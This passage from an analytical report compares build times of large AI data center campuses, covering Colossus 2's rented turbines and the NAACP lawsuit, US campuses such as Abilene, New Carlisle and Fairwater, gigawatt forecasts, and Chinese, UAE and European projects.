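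SpaceX nevertheless kept a version of the claim in its prospectus, which calls xAI the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". The same passage gives about 1.0 GW of computing power for Colossus and Colossus 2 together, so neither site had a gigawatt on its own at the time. A single cluster would have reached a gigawatt only if SpaceX ran the two sites as one, which it does not say.

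### A warehouse in one state and turbines in another

xAI again started with an existing building, a large warehouse dating from 2023. The site had much less energy available than the old Electrolux factory. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* describes a site with no utility power and only a small domestic gas line. In May 2025, MLGW, the Memphis utility, was studying grid connections of 260 MW to 1.1 GW, and xAI had not submitted a final request.

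xAI therefore put its power plant somewhere else. In mid-2025 it bought a closed Duke Energy plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the state line, and ran medium-voltage lines from there to the warehouse. The Greater Memphis Chamber had said in May that no turbines for the project would stand in Memphis, where xAI's first ones had caused so much opposition. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may also have expected faster approval in Mississippi.

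xAI got turbines sooner by renting them. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out generating equipment, owned about 600 MW of gas turbines in September 2025, of which about 400 MW served xAI. Solaris also leased equipment from other owners to deliver faster. As the site grew, SpaceX began buying turbines as well, and in April 2026 it agreed to pay about $2 billion for mobile ones.

Electricity was probably the last requirement to be met for the first cluster. The chillers were in place by 22 August, 58 days before Epoch AI's date for the cluster. On 8 September, Epoch AI saw several turbines at Southaven that were not fully connected. About a week later, Ontiveros and colleagues counted seven 35 MW turbines in operation, a total of 245 MW. The cluster needed about 335 MW at full load, including cooling, so xAI could have started the cluster before there was enough power to run all of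 it. But crews were also still installing racks during these weeks, and that work may have taken just as long.

Batteries next to the data center smooth out swings in demand, as at the first site. By November 2026 the campus had 1,377 Tesla Megapacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. According to the Russian-language article *Colossus 2 набирает мощность* (2026), SpaceX plans for 3.3 gigawatt-hours of storage. That is enough to run the 946 MW of computers and their cooling for about two and a half hours, which could cover a short turbine failure but not replace a power plant.

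The grid connection came at the end of November 2026, 406 days after the first cluster. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) quotes TVA's confirmation that the site is connected. Musk said this would add almost a gigawatt. TVA has not confirmed that figure, and the last approval on record was for more than 100 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). The site had over a million H100e after 472 days. If xAI had waited for the grid connection before running anything, it would have had none running there for the first 639 days.

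### The dispute over the Mississippi turbines

The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) told xAI in 2025 that the company did not need air permits for the turbines. MDEQ understood that they would be "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and allowed them to run for up to 12 months. It still says they comply with state rules. When the permanent turbines fell behind schedule, MDEQ let some of the temporary ones run for another five months, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

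The NAACP sued on 14 April 2026, arguing that xAI had built a power plant without the construction and operating permits that the Clean Air Act requires. Its lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center say that a turbine on a trailer is still a stationary source under federal law because it cannot propel itself. According to the complaint, there were at least 27 turbines, which could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, as well as formaldehyde and fine particles. More turbines arrived during the lawsuit. MDEQ later confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59, with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW, in images from mid-May.

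xAI argued that the turbines are mobile and therefore exempt, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that private lawsuits under the act are unconstitutional. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, xAI answered that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The Justice Department joined the case in June and asked the court to dismiss it. The department said that permitting was Mississippi's responsibility and that such lawsuits could harm national security, IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reported.

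Judge Debra Brown refused the Justice Department's request on 19 October 2026 and xAI's request on 30 October. In the second ruling, she found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). This finding removes xAI's main defense, but she had not yet ruled on whether to stop the turbines while the case continues.

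By then the turbines had powered the site for a year. MDEQ approved 41 permanent turbines totaling about 1.2 GW in March 2026, but SpaceX had installed none of them by mid-May. If xAI had waited for that permit, its first cluster would have started more than four months later, and probably much later than that. But xAI might have applied sooner if it had known it needed a permit, so the exemption may have saved less time than this. SpaceX agreed in July 2026 to remove 69 temporary turbines over the following year, and in November state regulators upheld the permit for the permanent ones.

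The company has faced only small penalties so far. In October 2026 it disclosed a notice in which MDEQ said that earthwork at three sites had begun before the stormwater permit covered them. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reported that MDEQ sought about $6.1 million. SpaceX said it was cooperating. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion. If the hardware lasts five years, leaving it idle costs nearly $20 million a day, so the penalty would equal the cost of about seven and a half hours of delay.

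### Adding clusters to a prepared site

SpaceX cites its figure of 64 days for the second cluster as proof that it can expand quickly once a facility exists. The figure is plausible for the installation work, which would have averaged about 1,700 GPUs a day. But Epoch AI found no sign of the second cluster in an image from 13 January and dates it to 6 April, 169 days after the first. If the second cluster came online between the images from those two dates, the 64 days began between 10 November and 1 February, at least three weeks after the first cluster was running.

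Crews spent part of the interval outside, building a large array of air-cooled condensers, which release heat without using water. The array went up between October and January and was operating by April. The 64-day figure therefore very likely excludes work on cooling, just as the 91-day figure does. A builder starting with only the finished warehouse and the chips could not have added the second cluster in 64 days.

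The third step was the fastest. Epoch AI's estimate rose by 456 MW in the 70 days from 6 April to 15 June, and the prospectus implies at least 220,000 more GPUs, or over 3,100 a day if crews installed them all in that time. Installation may have taken longer, because much of the work had started before the second cluster was finished. Two more condenser arrays were already under construction in January, and SpaceX added about 500 MW of turbines between March and May.

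The average over both expansions is a fairer measure of repeat builds. SpaceX added 707 MW of IT power in the 239 days after the first cluster, or about 3 MW a day, nearly three times the rate at which xAI built that cluster. SpaceX now had crews, suppliers and a power plant site in place and could work on several clusters at once. The site was otherwise not much better prepared at the start of this period, since it lacked most of the cooling and turbines it would need.

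It seems to have kept up about the same pace that summer. Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* gives the company's total capacity as 1.7 GW at the end of September, up from 1.4 GW three months earlier, an increase of about 3 MW a day. Musk's September post had a more ambitious schedule, in which he expected another 220,000 GPUs to be fully operational the following week, 220,000 more in November and, with luck, another 220,000 by late December.

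The first of these groups probably belongs to Minihard, a new building beside the warehouse. The next two sites are both in Southaven, where SpaceX is putting up two buildings on a former police and fire training ground, which it calls Gun Range, and converting a warehouse that used to store Spam. Musk expected Gun Range to start by the end of November, but on 1 December Skidmore said two data centers in the area were still in development. Epoch AI projects 1,531 MW of IT power for Colossus 2 in February 2027.

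SemiAnalysis observed in November that SpaceX now begins building well before it decides how to power a site. This saves time only if the electricity arrives before the halls are ready. Tom's Hardware, summarizing the firm's analysis, reported 89 turbines at Southaven with a total capacity of about 2.5 GW. SpaceX must retire about half of that capacity by July 2027, and SemiAnalysis expects a shortfall of about 300 MW even if the grid eventually supplies 1.2 GW.

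## Other large American campuses, and how typical the fast cases are

The builds in Memphis and Abilene were faster than most. Among twelve sites with usable dates, the median time from construction start to first operation was about 16 months, and three of the largest took 30 to 42 months. Starting with an existing building and a power supply mattered more than size, which explains little of the difference.

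### Amazon's air-cooled campus in Indiana

Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, which houses chips used by the AI company Anthropic, started up about as quickly as Abilene but with nearly four times the power. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, land clearing began on 9 February 2024, and seven buildings with a total of 398 MW of IT power were operating 500 days later, on 23 June 2025. Abilene's first building had 103 MW after 483 days.

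Amazon gives a much shorter build time. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), construction began in September 2024 and the seven buildings were running within seven months, by about April 2025. The April date could well be right, since Epoch AI chose June only because the roofs had been complete for over five months. But the September start leaves out seven months of earlier work on the land, and the time from the start of clearing to April is about 14 months.

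Amazon probably saved the most time by cooling the buildings with outside air, which meant it didn't need the chillers and towers that other builders had to install. This works because Amazon's Trainium2 chips run at low power. In October 2025 about 500,000 of them were running, at roughly 800 watts of IT power each, compared with 1,390 watts for an H100 in Memphis. The New York Times' *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI* reported that Amazon makes up for the weaker chips by packing in twice as many. But New Carlisle needs about 64 percent more IT power than Abilene for the same computing capacity. WhatJobs' *Inside Amazon's Indiana AI Megaproject* instead attributes the speed to four general contractors and liquid cooling, but the liquid cooling claim contradicts Epoch AI's description of the site.

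### Microsoft's Fairwater campuses

Microsoft's two Fairwater campuses took about twice as long. The developer QTS is building the one near Atlanta, and Microsoft is the tenant. Land clearing there began on 9 April 2023, and the first two buildings were operating on 14 October 2025, 919 days later, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. In Wisconsin, the first building started operating on 16 April 2026, 1,007 days after clearing began, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Microsoft's target was early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center*, so it was not very late by its own schedule.

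Part of the delay in Atlanta came from the design, in which buildings work in pairs. One building looked ready first, but Epoch AI didn't count it as operational until the other was finished. Microsoft avoided one slow purchase there by relying on the grid instead of backup generators, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Announces Fairwater, Its AI Superfactory Located in Atlanta*, but the build evidently still wasn't fast.

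In Wisconsin, the cooling equipment and generators looked complete on 26 September 2025, so the remaining work took 202 days. Microsoft redesigned the later part of the campus, and by May 2026 crews had regraded the land for nine new buildings. Epoch AI had expected the whole site to be running by September 2027 but now estimates May 2028.

### Meta's tents in Ohio

Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, took the longest to start operating but includes some very fast construction. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* begins its timeline with land clearing in April 2022 and has 76 MW operating 42 months later, in October 2025. For most of that time Meta was building a conventional data center. It switched the site to large-scale AI work only in early 2025, according to GlobeSt. It then combined its own buildings with leased ones and long weatherproof tents. Measuredai's *Meta's Prometheus and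 Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* says the tents can go up in months instead of the usual four years.

The tents went up quickly, but the gas plants that were to power them took longer. Crews began clearing land for the northern group around 1 June 2025, and five tents had roofs by 18 January 2026. According to city permits cited by Baxtel's *Meta*, work on the southern row started between April and August 2025. The southern tents looked structurally complete in May 2026, but crews were still working on the gas plant next door. On 31 August 2026, an infrared drone video showed warm roof vents on four of the six tents and about 69 percent of the plant's turbine capacity running. So a southern tent took roughly 12 to 17 months from start to operation, about the same as a solid building in Abilene.

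The twelve northern tents looked finished by then but had no power plant. Epoch AI expects six of them to start by the end of November 2026. It expects the other six to start in July 2028, when a third gas plant is due, so those could stand idle for almost two years.

### Thirteen sites compared

The table adds Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which is still under construction, and five small sites. Dates for four of the small sites come from Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data. Dates for the fifth, built for the cloud company Nebius, come from *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article. For Colossus, first operation means the 100,000-GPU phase. The last column gives the choice or event that most changed the pace.

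| Site | Construction start | First operation | Months | IT power then | IT power by late 2026 | Main influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Apr 2024 | Sep 2024 | 4 | 139 MW | Over 300 MW, per Anthropic | Empty factory, gas turbines |
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | 8 | 239 MW | 1,246 MW | Existing warehouse, rented turbines |
| Abilene | May 2024 | Sep 2025 | 16 | 103 MW | 824 MW | Substation already there |
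| New Carlisle | Feb 2024 | Jun 2025 | 16 | 398 MW | 1,037 MW | Air cooling |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Apr 2023 | Oct 2025 | 30 | 321 MW | 636 MW | Paired buildings (slower) |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Jul 2023 | Apr 2026 | 33 | 369 MW | 369 MW | Redesign of later phase (slower) |
| Prometheus | Apr 2022 | Oct 2025 | 42 | 76 MW | 471 MW in August | Tents and leased halls |
| Hyperion | Dec 2024 | Jan 2028, expected | 36 | 1,632 MW, expected | 0 | Very large first phase (slower) |
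| Nebius, New Jersey | Mar 2025 | Jan or Feb 2026 | 10–11 | 50 MW | At least 50 MW | Factory-made parts |
| CoreWeave, Dalton | May 2025 | Feb 2026 | 10 | 28 MW | 28 MW | Unclear |
| xAI, Atlanta | Jan 2024 | Feb 2025 | 13 | 17 MW | 17 MW | Leased space |
| CoreWeave, Norway | Jan 2024 | Jul 2025 | 18 | 42 MW | 42 MW | Unclear |
| Microsoft, San Antonio | Feb 2022 | Jul 2024 | 28 | 19 MW | 47 MW | Wait for a substation (slower) |

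The late-2026 figures for Colossus 2 and Abilene are from Epoch AI's November summary, which also lists Prometheus at 676 MW. The Prometheus figure seems to be a forecast for 30 November rather than an observation, so the table uses the August figure. Some of the small sites have unreliable start dates. For example, the time counted for xAI's Atlanta cluster runs from a local authority's approval of the investment to around the time of a news report about the site.

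Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest sites go "from empty land to operational in under two years". Of the five big new campuses in operation, only Abilene and New Carlisle did so that quickly. The three sites where xAI used an existing building took 4, 8 and 13 months, while the nine new builds took 10 to 42 months, with a median of 18.

### Forecasts of the first gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that five campuses would pass 1 GW of facility power by July 2026. It estimated that the sites it tracked would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. The table compares the five projections with Epoch AI's later data. Where only a figure for IT power is available, facility power is 1.2 to 1.4 times that figure.

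| Site | Projected date for 1 GW | Later estimate | Years from construction start |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2.1 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between 6 April and 15 June 2026 | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | Not expected (760 to 890 MW) | None |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Between January and July 2027 | 4.8 to 5.2 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 2.4 |

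Only two of the five campuses had reached a gigawatt by the end of July. Abilene probably reached it in November, four months late. Atlanta fell short because its four buildings, which were running by June, need less power than projected. The forecast for Prometheus was the least accurate. According to GlobeSt, Epoch AI had expected the site to have more than 1,360 MW by late 2026.

All five forecasts were too optimistic. The low end of the range, 12 months, was xAI's target for Colossus 2, which xAI missed. Epoch AI's dates mark when it had evidence, so New Carlisle and Colossus 2 may have been slightly less late than those dates suggest. News readers would have had little sense of this uncertainty. Quartz, for example, reported that five gigawatt-scale data centers "are arriving this year".

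### How much of the 2026 capacity is late

Estimates of how much planned capacity would be late in 2026 mostly fall between 30 and 50 percent. The most widely quoted comes from Sightline Climate (2026), an energy data firm, which counted at least 16 GW due worldwide that year in about 140 projects and judged 30 to 50 percent of it unlikely to be ready by December. Up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction in February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The firm considers a build time of 12 to 18 months typical, so hardly any of that 11 GW could open in 2026, and about 69 percent of the total would be late. Either the firm's estimate was too low or it had missed a lot of construction.

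Sightline probably missed some construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it finds about 5 GW under construction in the United States, while the two biggest cloud companies alone are building more than that. They sell a competing forecast, but Epoch AI's data supports them. Between the end of 2025 and late 2026, Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle, Prometheus and the two Fairwater sites together added about 3.1 GW of IT power, or roughly 4 GW with cooling. Crews were also building Hyperion, which will need about 2 GW more. These seven sites alone exceed Sightline's total for the whole country. Sightline tracks sites announced since 2024, which may explain part of the gap.

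Other estimates are similar, but not all are independent. The satellite analytics firm SynMax thought almost 40 percent of American projects were at risk of falling behind, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. According to a white paper from the Oxford Smith School and the financial firm Marex, up to half of planned AI data centers are behind schedule. In July, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) presented findings from a firm called Currence, but the numbers exactly match Sightline's from February, including the 777 sites tracked.

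Sightline's figures for 2025 are more useful because it counted after the year had ended. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reported that of 110 projects due that year, 26 percent were late and another 10 percent had quietly moved their dates. A reasonable estimate is therefore that about a third of announced projects miss their original date.

Most explanations for the delays start with electricity. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment. According to Tom's Hardware, manufacturers cannot keep up with orders for transformers, batteries and switchgear (the equipment that connects and protects circuits). Quartz gives an average wait of 128 weeks for a large transformer, compared with the usual one to two years in 2024, and a wait of up to seven years for a gas turbine.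 Labor and permits also cause delays.

Three cases in Knuhtsen and colleagues' article show how these problems play out:

- The developer of the Nebius site in New Jersey promised its first 50 MW in four months. Suppliers delivered late, and the electrical and cooling work took much longer than the shell. It needed 10 to 11 months, so the project was badly late and still faster than nearly every other new build in the table.
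- Core Scientific, which was preparing sites for CoreWeave, fell behind in Denton, Texas. It blamed permits, weather and a redesign for Nvidia's GB200 chips. SemiAnalysis suspects that a transformer also exploded.
- Oracle told investors in June 2026 to expect its New Mexico campus in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects 2029. State regulators would not accept the emission limits proposed for the gas turbines, so Oracle switched to fuel cells. Those still needed a new pipeline, and the state refused to let it cross public land.

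In Memphis, local officials let xAI run turbines for about a year without permits. Oracle could not do the same in New Mexico, although it had plenty of money and a customer waiting.

### Why the fast builds look normal

Companies publicize clusters they finish in four months, but developers usually say nothing when they fail to get a grid connection. The developer Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no physical progress in satellite images and little on the company's website except a contact button. Even at the well-known Stargate project's site in Lordstown, Ohio, Epoch AI saw some cleared land but no large-scale data center construction in February 2026.

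An analyst interviewed by Fortune (2026) said that only a third of planned projects are under active development and that many of the rest will never get built. By April 2026, companies had asked the Texas grid operator to connect more than 410 GW of large loads, nearly five times the state's record demand.

Someone who has read only about Colossus, Colossus 2 and Abilene, which took 4, 8 and 16 months to build, would probably guess that 8 months is normal. The median for all twelve finished sites in the table is 16 months, but that excludes projects that are stuck. Suppose we add four sites that will take longer than 28 months, so that slow projects make up a quarter of the total, close to the 26 percent of projects that ran late in 2025. The median then rises to about 23 months. The famous cases therefore make the normal build look two to three times as fast as it is. This estimate is rough,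 because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and the twelve are not a random sample.

Headlines about delays, by contrast, make construction look slower than it is, because many of the projects they count never had land, permits or equipment orders. The finished sites are a better guide to how long a well-funded builder would need.

### Does a bigger cluster take longer?

In an essay on AI investment, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing capacity adds about a year to the lead time between planning an AI model and releasing it. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately, but it needs about six months to buy tens of thousands, and one to two years if it must build a data center. Epoch AI estimates two to three years for very large sites, which cost $10 billion to $30 billion.

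The campuses that grew in stages fit this pattern well. Colossus 2 had 11 times the capacity of the first Colossus cluster after 472 days, 341 more than the first cluster took. Abilene took another 401 days to go from one building to eight. But these figures partly reflect when the companies ordered each stage, and Epoch AI notes in the essay that work on several buildings may overlap.

If size itself slowed construction, the sites that started with more power should also have taken longer to start. A rank correlation tests this. Its value is 1 if every bigger site took longer, and about 0 if size makes no difference:

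1 − 6 × 242 ÷ (12 × 143) = 0.15

Here 242 is the sum of the squared differences between each finished site's rank by initial power and its rank by build time. The resulting rank correlation is very weak. Leaving out xAI's three retrofits raises it to 0.30, which could still easily be chance with nine sites. Microsoft's 19 MW in San Antonio took 28 months because the substation wasn't ready, while New Carlisle had 398 MW after 16 months.

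Cost does not reliably predict build time either. Fairwater Wisconsin, at $14 billion, took 2.8 years, as the essay would predict, but Colossus 2 cost more than twice as much and took 1.3 years. The essay gave Hyperion, its example of a slow giant, a lead time of four to five years, with completion in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now puts the first phase in January 2028, three years after land clearing. Power isn't the obstacle, since according to the same page new substations will be ready to supply 1.8 GW by December 2026, 13 months before the computers are due to start.

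Epoch AI says the effect could be smaller, perhaps four months for each tenfold increase. It also applies the rule mainly to a company's total computing capacity, where the longest waits are for new chip factories, and data on single sites can't test that part. Longer projects have not yet slowed the growth of the largest sites. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate equivalent to tenfold growth in about 23 months. Builders can maintain this rate by starting the next site early, as xAI did when it began Colossus 2 ten months after Colossus.

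## Build times in China and in state-backed projects elsewhere

Large Chinese campuses have not started up noticeably faster than American ones, although the Chinese state plans the grid and controls the land. The three Chinese campuses with usable satellite records took 15 to 20 months from construction start to first operation, compared with a median of 16 months for the twelve mostly American sites. A state-backed campus in Abu Dhabi is on a similar schedule. The Chinese dates are weaker evidence than the American ones, and none of them show how long the chips took to install.

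### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, runs its own Ascend processors at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The site is part of a national program that moves computing inland, where land and electricity are cheap. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, land clearing began on 8 October 2023, after an official ceremony.

| Date | Event | Days since clearing | Running total |
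|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete, Building 4 nearly so | 505 | None |
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 operating | 612 | 19,000 H100e, 42 MW |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 operating | 947 | 41,000 H100e, 87 MW |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 operating | 1,045 | 81,000 H100e, 170 MW |
| 22 December 2026 | Building 2 operating (estimate) | 1,171 | 104,000 H100e, 216 MW |

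The dates for the first three buildings to operate come from satellite images that show colored ghosting around the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were turning. Building 1 could have started weeks before its June image. Turning fans show that something inside is producing heat, but not how many chips are running.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the four buildings' IT capacity at 286 MW, based on the number and size of their cooling units. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two cross-checks, a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators, so the estimate is probably about right. Epoch AI then assumes that 76 percent of the racks are occupied, which lowers the figure to about 216 MW. The 76 percent is a reported average for the surrounding development zone, and Huawei's own occupancy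 rate could be quite different.

The chip count is much less certain. Cottier and Bye estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B are operating, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. They used Huawei's sales to infer which chips would fill the racks, assuming chips enter use four months after sale. This is a reasonable way to estimate capacity, but it can't show whether a finished hall waited for chips, because it assumes the chips were there when the building started operating.

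Official figures suggest the estimate could be too high. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) cites local documents that put the whole zone's AI computing at 146,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second), while Epoch AI estimates 160,000 for Huawei alone, counted in 8-bit operations. The two figures are compatible if the officials counted 16-bit operations, which the same chips perform about half as fast.

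### Zhangbei and Ulanqab

Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, started operating faster. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* reports that groundwork began on 1 May 2024 and that three buildings with 85 MW were operating by 17 September 2025, 504 days later. By then an image showed new chillers on all three buildings and a large substation connected to transmission lines. A December image showed snow in the fans of some chillers on the next group of buildings. Warm air from running chillers would have melted it, so those chillers were probably off. Epoch AI expected that group to be ready on 3 January 2026, bringing the site to 169 MW, but has no later image to confirm it.

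Epoch AI had only two sharp images of Zhangbei. It estimates that the site holds 32,000 H100e of Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip designed for China to comply with American export limits. That is 5.3 kW per H100e, compared with 2.1 at Horinger and 0.81 at Abilene. If Alibaba installed different chips, the site's computing capacity could be several times higher with the same power.

The third campus belongs to VNET, a data center company, and is in Ulanqab, another city in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* dates land clearing to 25 March 2024, operation of the first 38 MW to 1 July 2025 and operation of 221 MW to 1 December 2025. The operation dates assume that fit-out took three months from the month when each building looked structurally complete, whereas Epoch AI's default is 150 days. With that default, the first building would have taken about 17 months instead of 15.

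According to Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub*, the first phase of VNET's Ulanqab cluster has been operating since October 2024. That date must refer to other buildings, because a satellite image of this campus from February 2025 shows five buildings without finished roofs.

VNET and the builders in Abilene both added IT power at about 0.36 MW a day. VNET took 616 days to reach 221 MW, and the first two Abilene buildings took 572 days to reach 206 MW.

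*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) claims that China "routinely delivers 100MW datacenter facilities in under 12 months", and credits prefabricated modules and the near absence of power shortages, labor shortages and protests. This seems to conflict with the record of the three campuses, none of which reached 100 MW within a year of construction start. The claim could still be true if it refers to single buildings, or if the 12 months begin after the site is cleared. Each of VNET's first five buildings took roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, but the next four are taking about two years each. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the claim, sells a database of Chinese data centers.

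### Buildings, electricity or chips

Electricity supply probably did not limit construction speed. The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* cites an estimate that building a transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, while China plans to add 1,500 GW of generating capacity by 2030. Local connections still have to be built, and ABC Color reported that a crew in Horinger was building a 220-kilovolt substation for a China Mobile data center in October 2026. But Epoch AI's timelines for the three campuses don't mention any finished building waiting for power.

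There is also little sign of a rush to finish the buildings. An official told Global Times that one Ulanqab zone had 22 computing projects under construction with nearly 30,000 workers. That is an average of fewer than 1,400 workers per project, compared with 7,000 a day at Abilene.

Chip supply is the most likely constraint. Envision, an energy company, opened a campus in Ulanqab on 6 August 2026 with room for a million GPUs, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Huawei had sold only about 907,000 of its 910C chips to all its customers by the end of March, by Cottier and Bye's count, so the campus is very unlikely to have opened full. TechNode (2026) reported that the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on how many Huawei can make.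 Epoch AI doubts that China can match Nvidia in the number of chips even if it makes more of the memory that AI chips need.

A rough calculation also indicates that China has far more data center floor space and power than Huawei has chips. Horinger uses about 1.5 kW of IT power per chip. At that rate, all 1.5 million 910B and 910C chips sold by March 2026 would use about 2.3 GW, less than a tenth of the 24 GW of Chinese data center capacity that Everlyn and colleagues count. The rest isn't empty, since much of the 24 GW is used for ordinary computing or Nvidia chips.

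Building 4 at Horinger is the best candidate for a hall that waited for chips. In a February 2025 image, it was structurally complete except for several cooling towers, and most of the paving and landscaping was finished that June. The first evidence of operation came 442 days after the February image. The images are consistent with Huawei delaying the last towers because it had no chips to cool, but also with the towers themselves being late.

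Some evidence also suggests that a general chip shortage is not holding up the data halls. Everlyn and colleagues write that limited chip supply has not stopped companies from filling AI data centers "at a remarkable speed". Tencent, the internet company, has estimated that installed GPUs in Chinese computing centers are busy less than 30 percent of the time on average, ABC Color reported, so some operators are short of customers rather than chips. One operator in Horinger told the news agency EFE that it installs only what customers have ordered, plus 10 percent.

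If halls do stand waiting, the time from clearing to operation says little about how fast anyone can assemble a cluster:

Time to operation = the later of (hall ready, chips delivered) + installation

In a hypothetical project, the hall is ready after 14 months, the chips arrive after 20 months, and installation takes two months. The satellite record would show a build time of 22 months. A state that already had the chips would need 16 months for the same project, or two months if it also had the hall.

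### How little the Chinese record can support

Three campuses are a small and unrepresentative sample of the more than 1,000 facilities that SemiAnalysis tracks in China. Published estimates of the country's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Global Times' *Can China’s chips power its AI boom?* argues that the build-out is "far from opaque" because companies publish their tenders, such as one from China Telecom for about 5,248 AI servers. Tenders show what companies buy, but not when a hall got power or when the first training job ran.

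The record therefore can't show whether China builds faster or slower than the United States, and it contains no measured time from first rack to first training. It also doesn't show the fastest China could build, because all three campuses grew in phases and an urgent or secret project might proceed quite differently.

### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a planned 1 GW cluster for OpenAI's use inside a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. The project launched in May 2025 (The National, 2025), and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* dates land clearing to 9 June.

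Epoch AI estimated that the first two buildings, with 200 MW, would be running on 1 December 2026. If so, they took 540 days, about a month less than the first two buildings in Abilene. But Epoch AI's latest sharp image was a year old, and in late November it still listed the site at 0 MW. It based the estimate partly on a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which is more than a year late. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first phase as almost finished and quoted an executive of a state AI company as saying that work had "never stopped".

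During the war in the Gulf, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that the UAE government is replacing its single AI campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. The first two buildings were well under way by then, so the redesign will probably affect later phases more. The redesign also makes Epoch AI's forecast of 1 GW by January 2028 look optimistic.

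Export licenses may be a tighter limit than construction. Reported agreements let the buyers acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the first 200 MW needs roughly 101,000 chips, about a full year's allowance. The remaining 1.77 million H100e in the forecast would take seven more years with the same chips. Newer chips will shorten that, but the buildings could easily be finished before the buyers are allowed enough chips to fill them.

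### JUPITER and Isambard-AI

Two European supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany and Isambard-AI in Britain, show how long a public purchase can take even when the building is simple. Both stand in prefabricated modules. The EU's supercomputing body chose the Jülich research center to host JUPITER in June 2022 and signed the main contract in October 2023. The machine has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. The German chancellor inaugurated it in September 2025, 23 months after the contract and 39 months after the choice of site. The British government announced £225 million for Isambard-AI in November 2023, and all 5,448 of its GH200s were in service by July 2025.

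Each GH200 contains one GPU of the H100's generation, so JUPITER is about a quarter of the size of the first Colossus cluster. xAI apparently went from first rack to 100,000 GPUs in 61 days. Constructing the buildings can't explain much of the difference in build time, but both governments bought a chip that was only just coming onto the market, and both built machines for many outside researchers, which requires more careful testing than a cluster for one company's own training runs. In Bristol, a small first phase of 168 GPUs was running about six months after the funding announcement.

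| Project | Start | First operation | Months | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | Clearing, Oct 2023 | Jun 2025, 42 MW | 20 | 170 MW after 34 months |
| Zhangbei | Groundwork, May 2024 | Sep 2025, 85 MW | 17 | 169 MW after 20 months (estimate) |
| VNET, Ulanqab | Clearing, Mar 2024 | Jul 2025, 38 MW | 15 | 221 MW after 20 months |
| Stargate UAE | Clearing, Jun 2025 | Dec 2026, 200 MW (estimate) | 18 | 1 GW after 31 months (forecast) |
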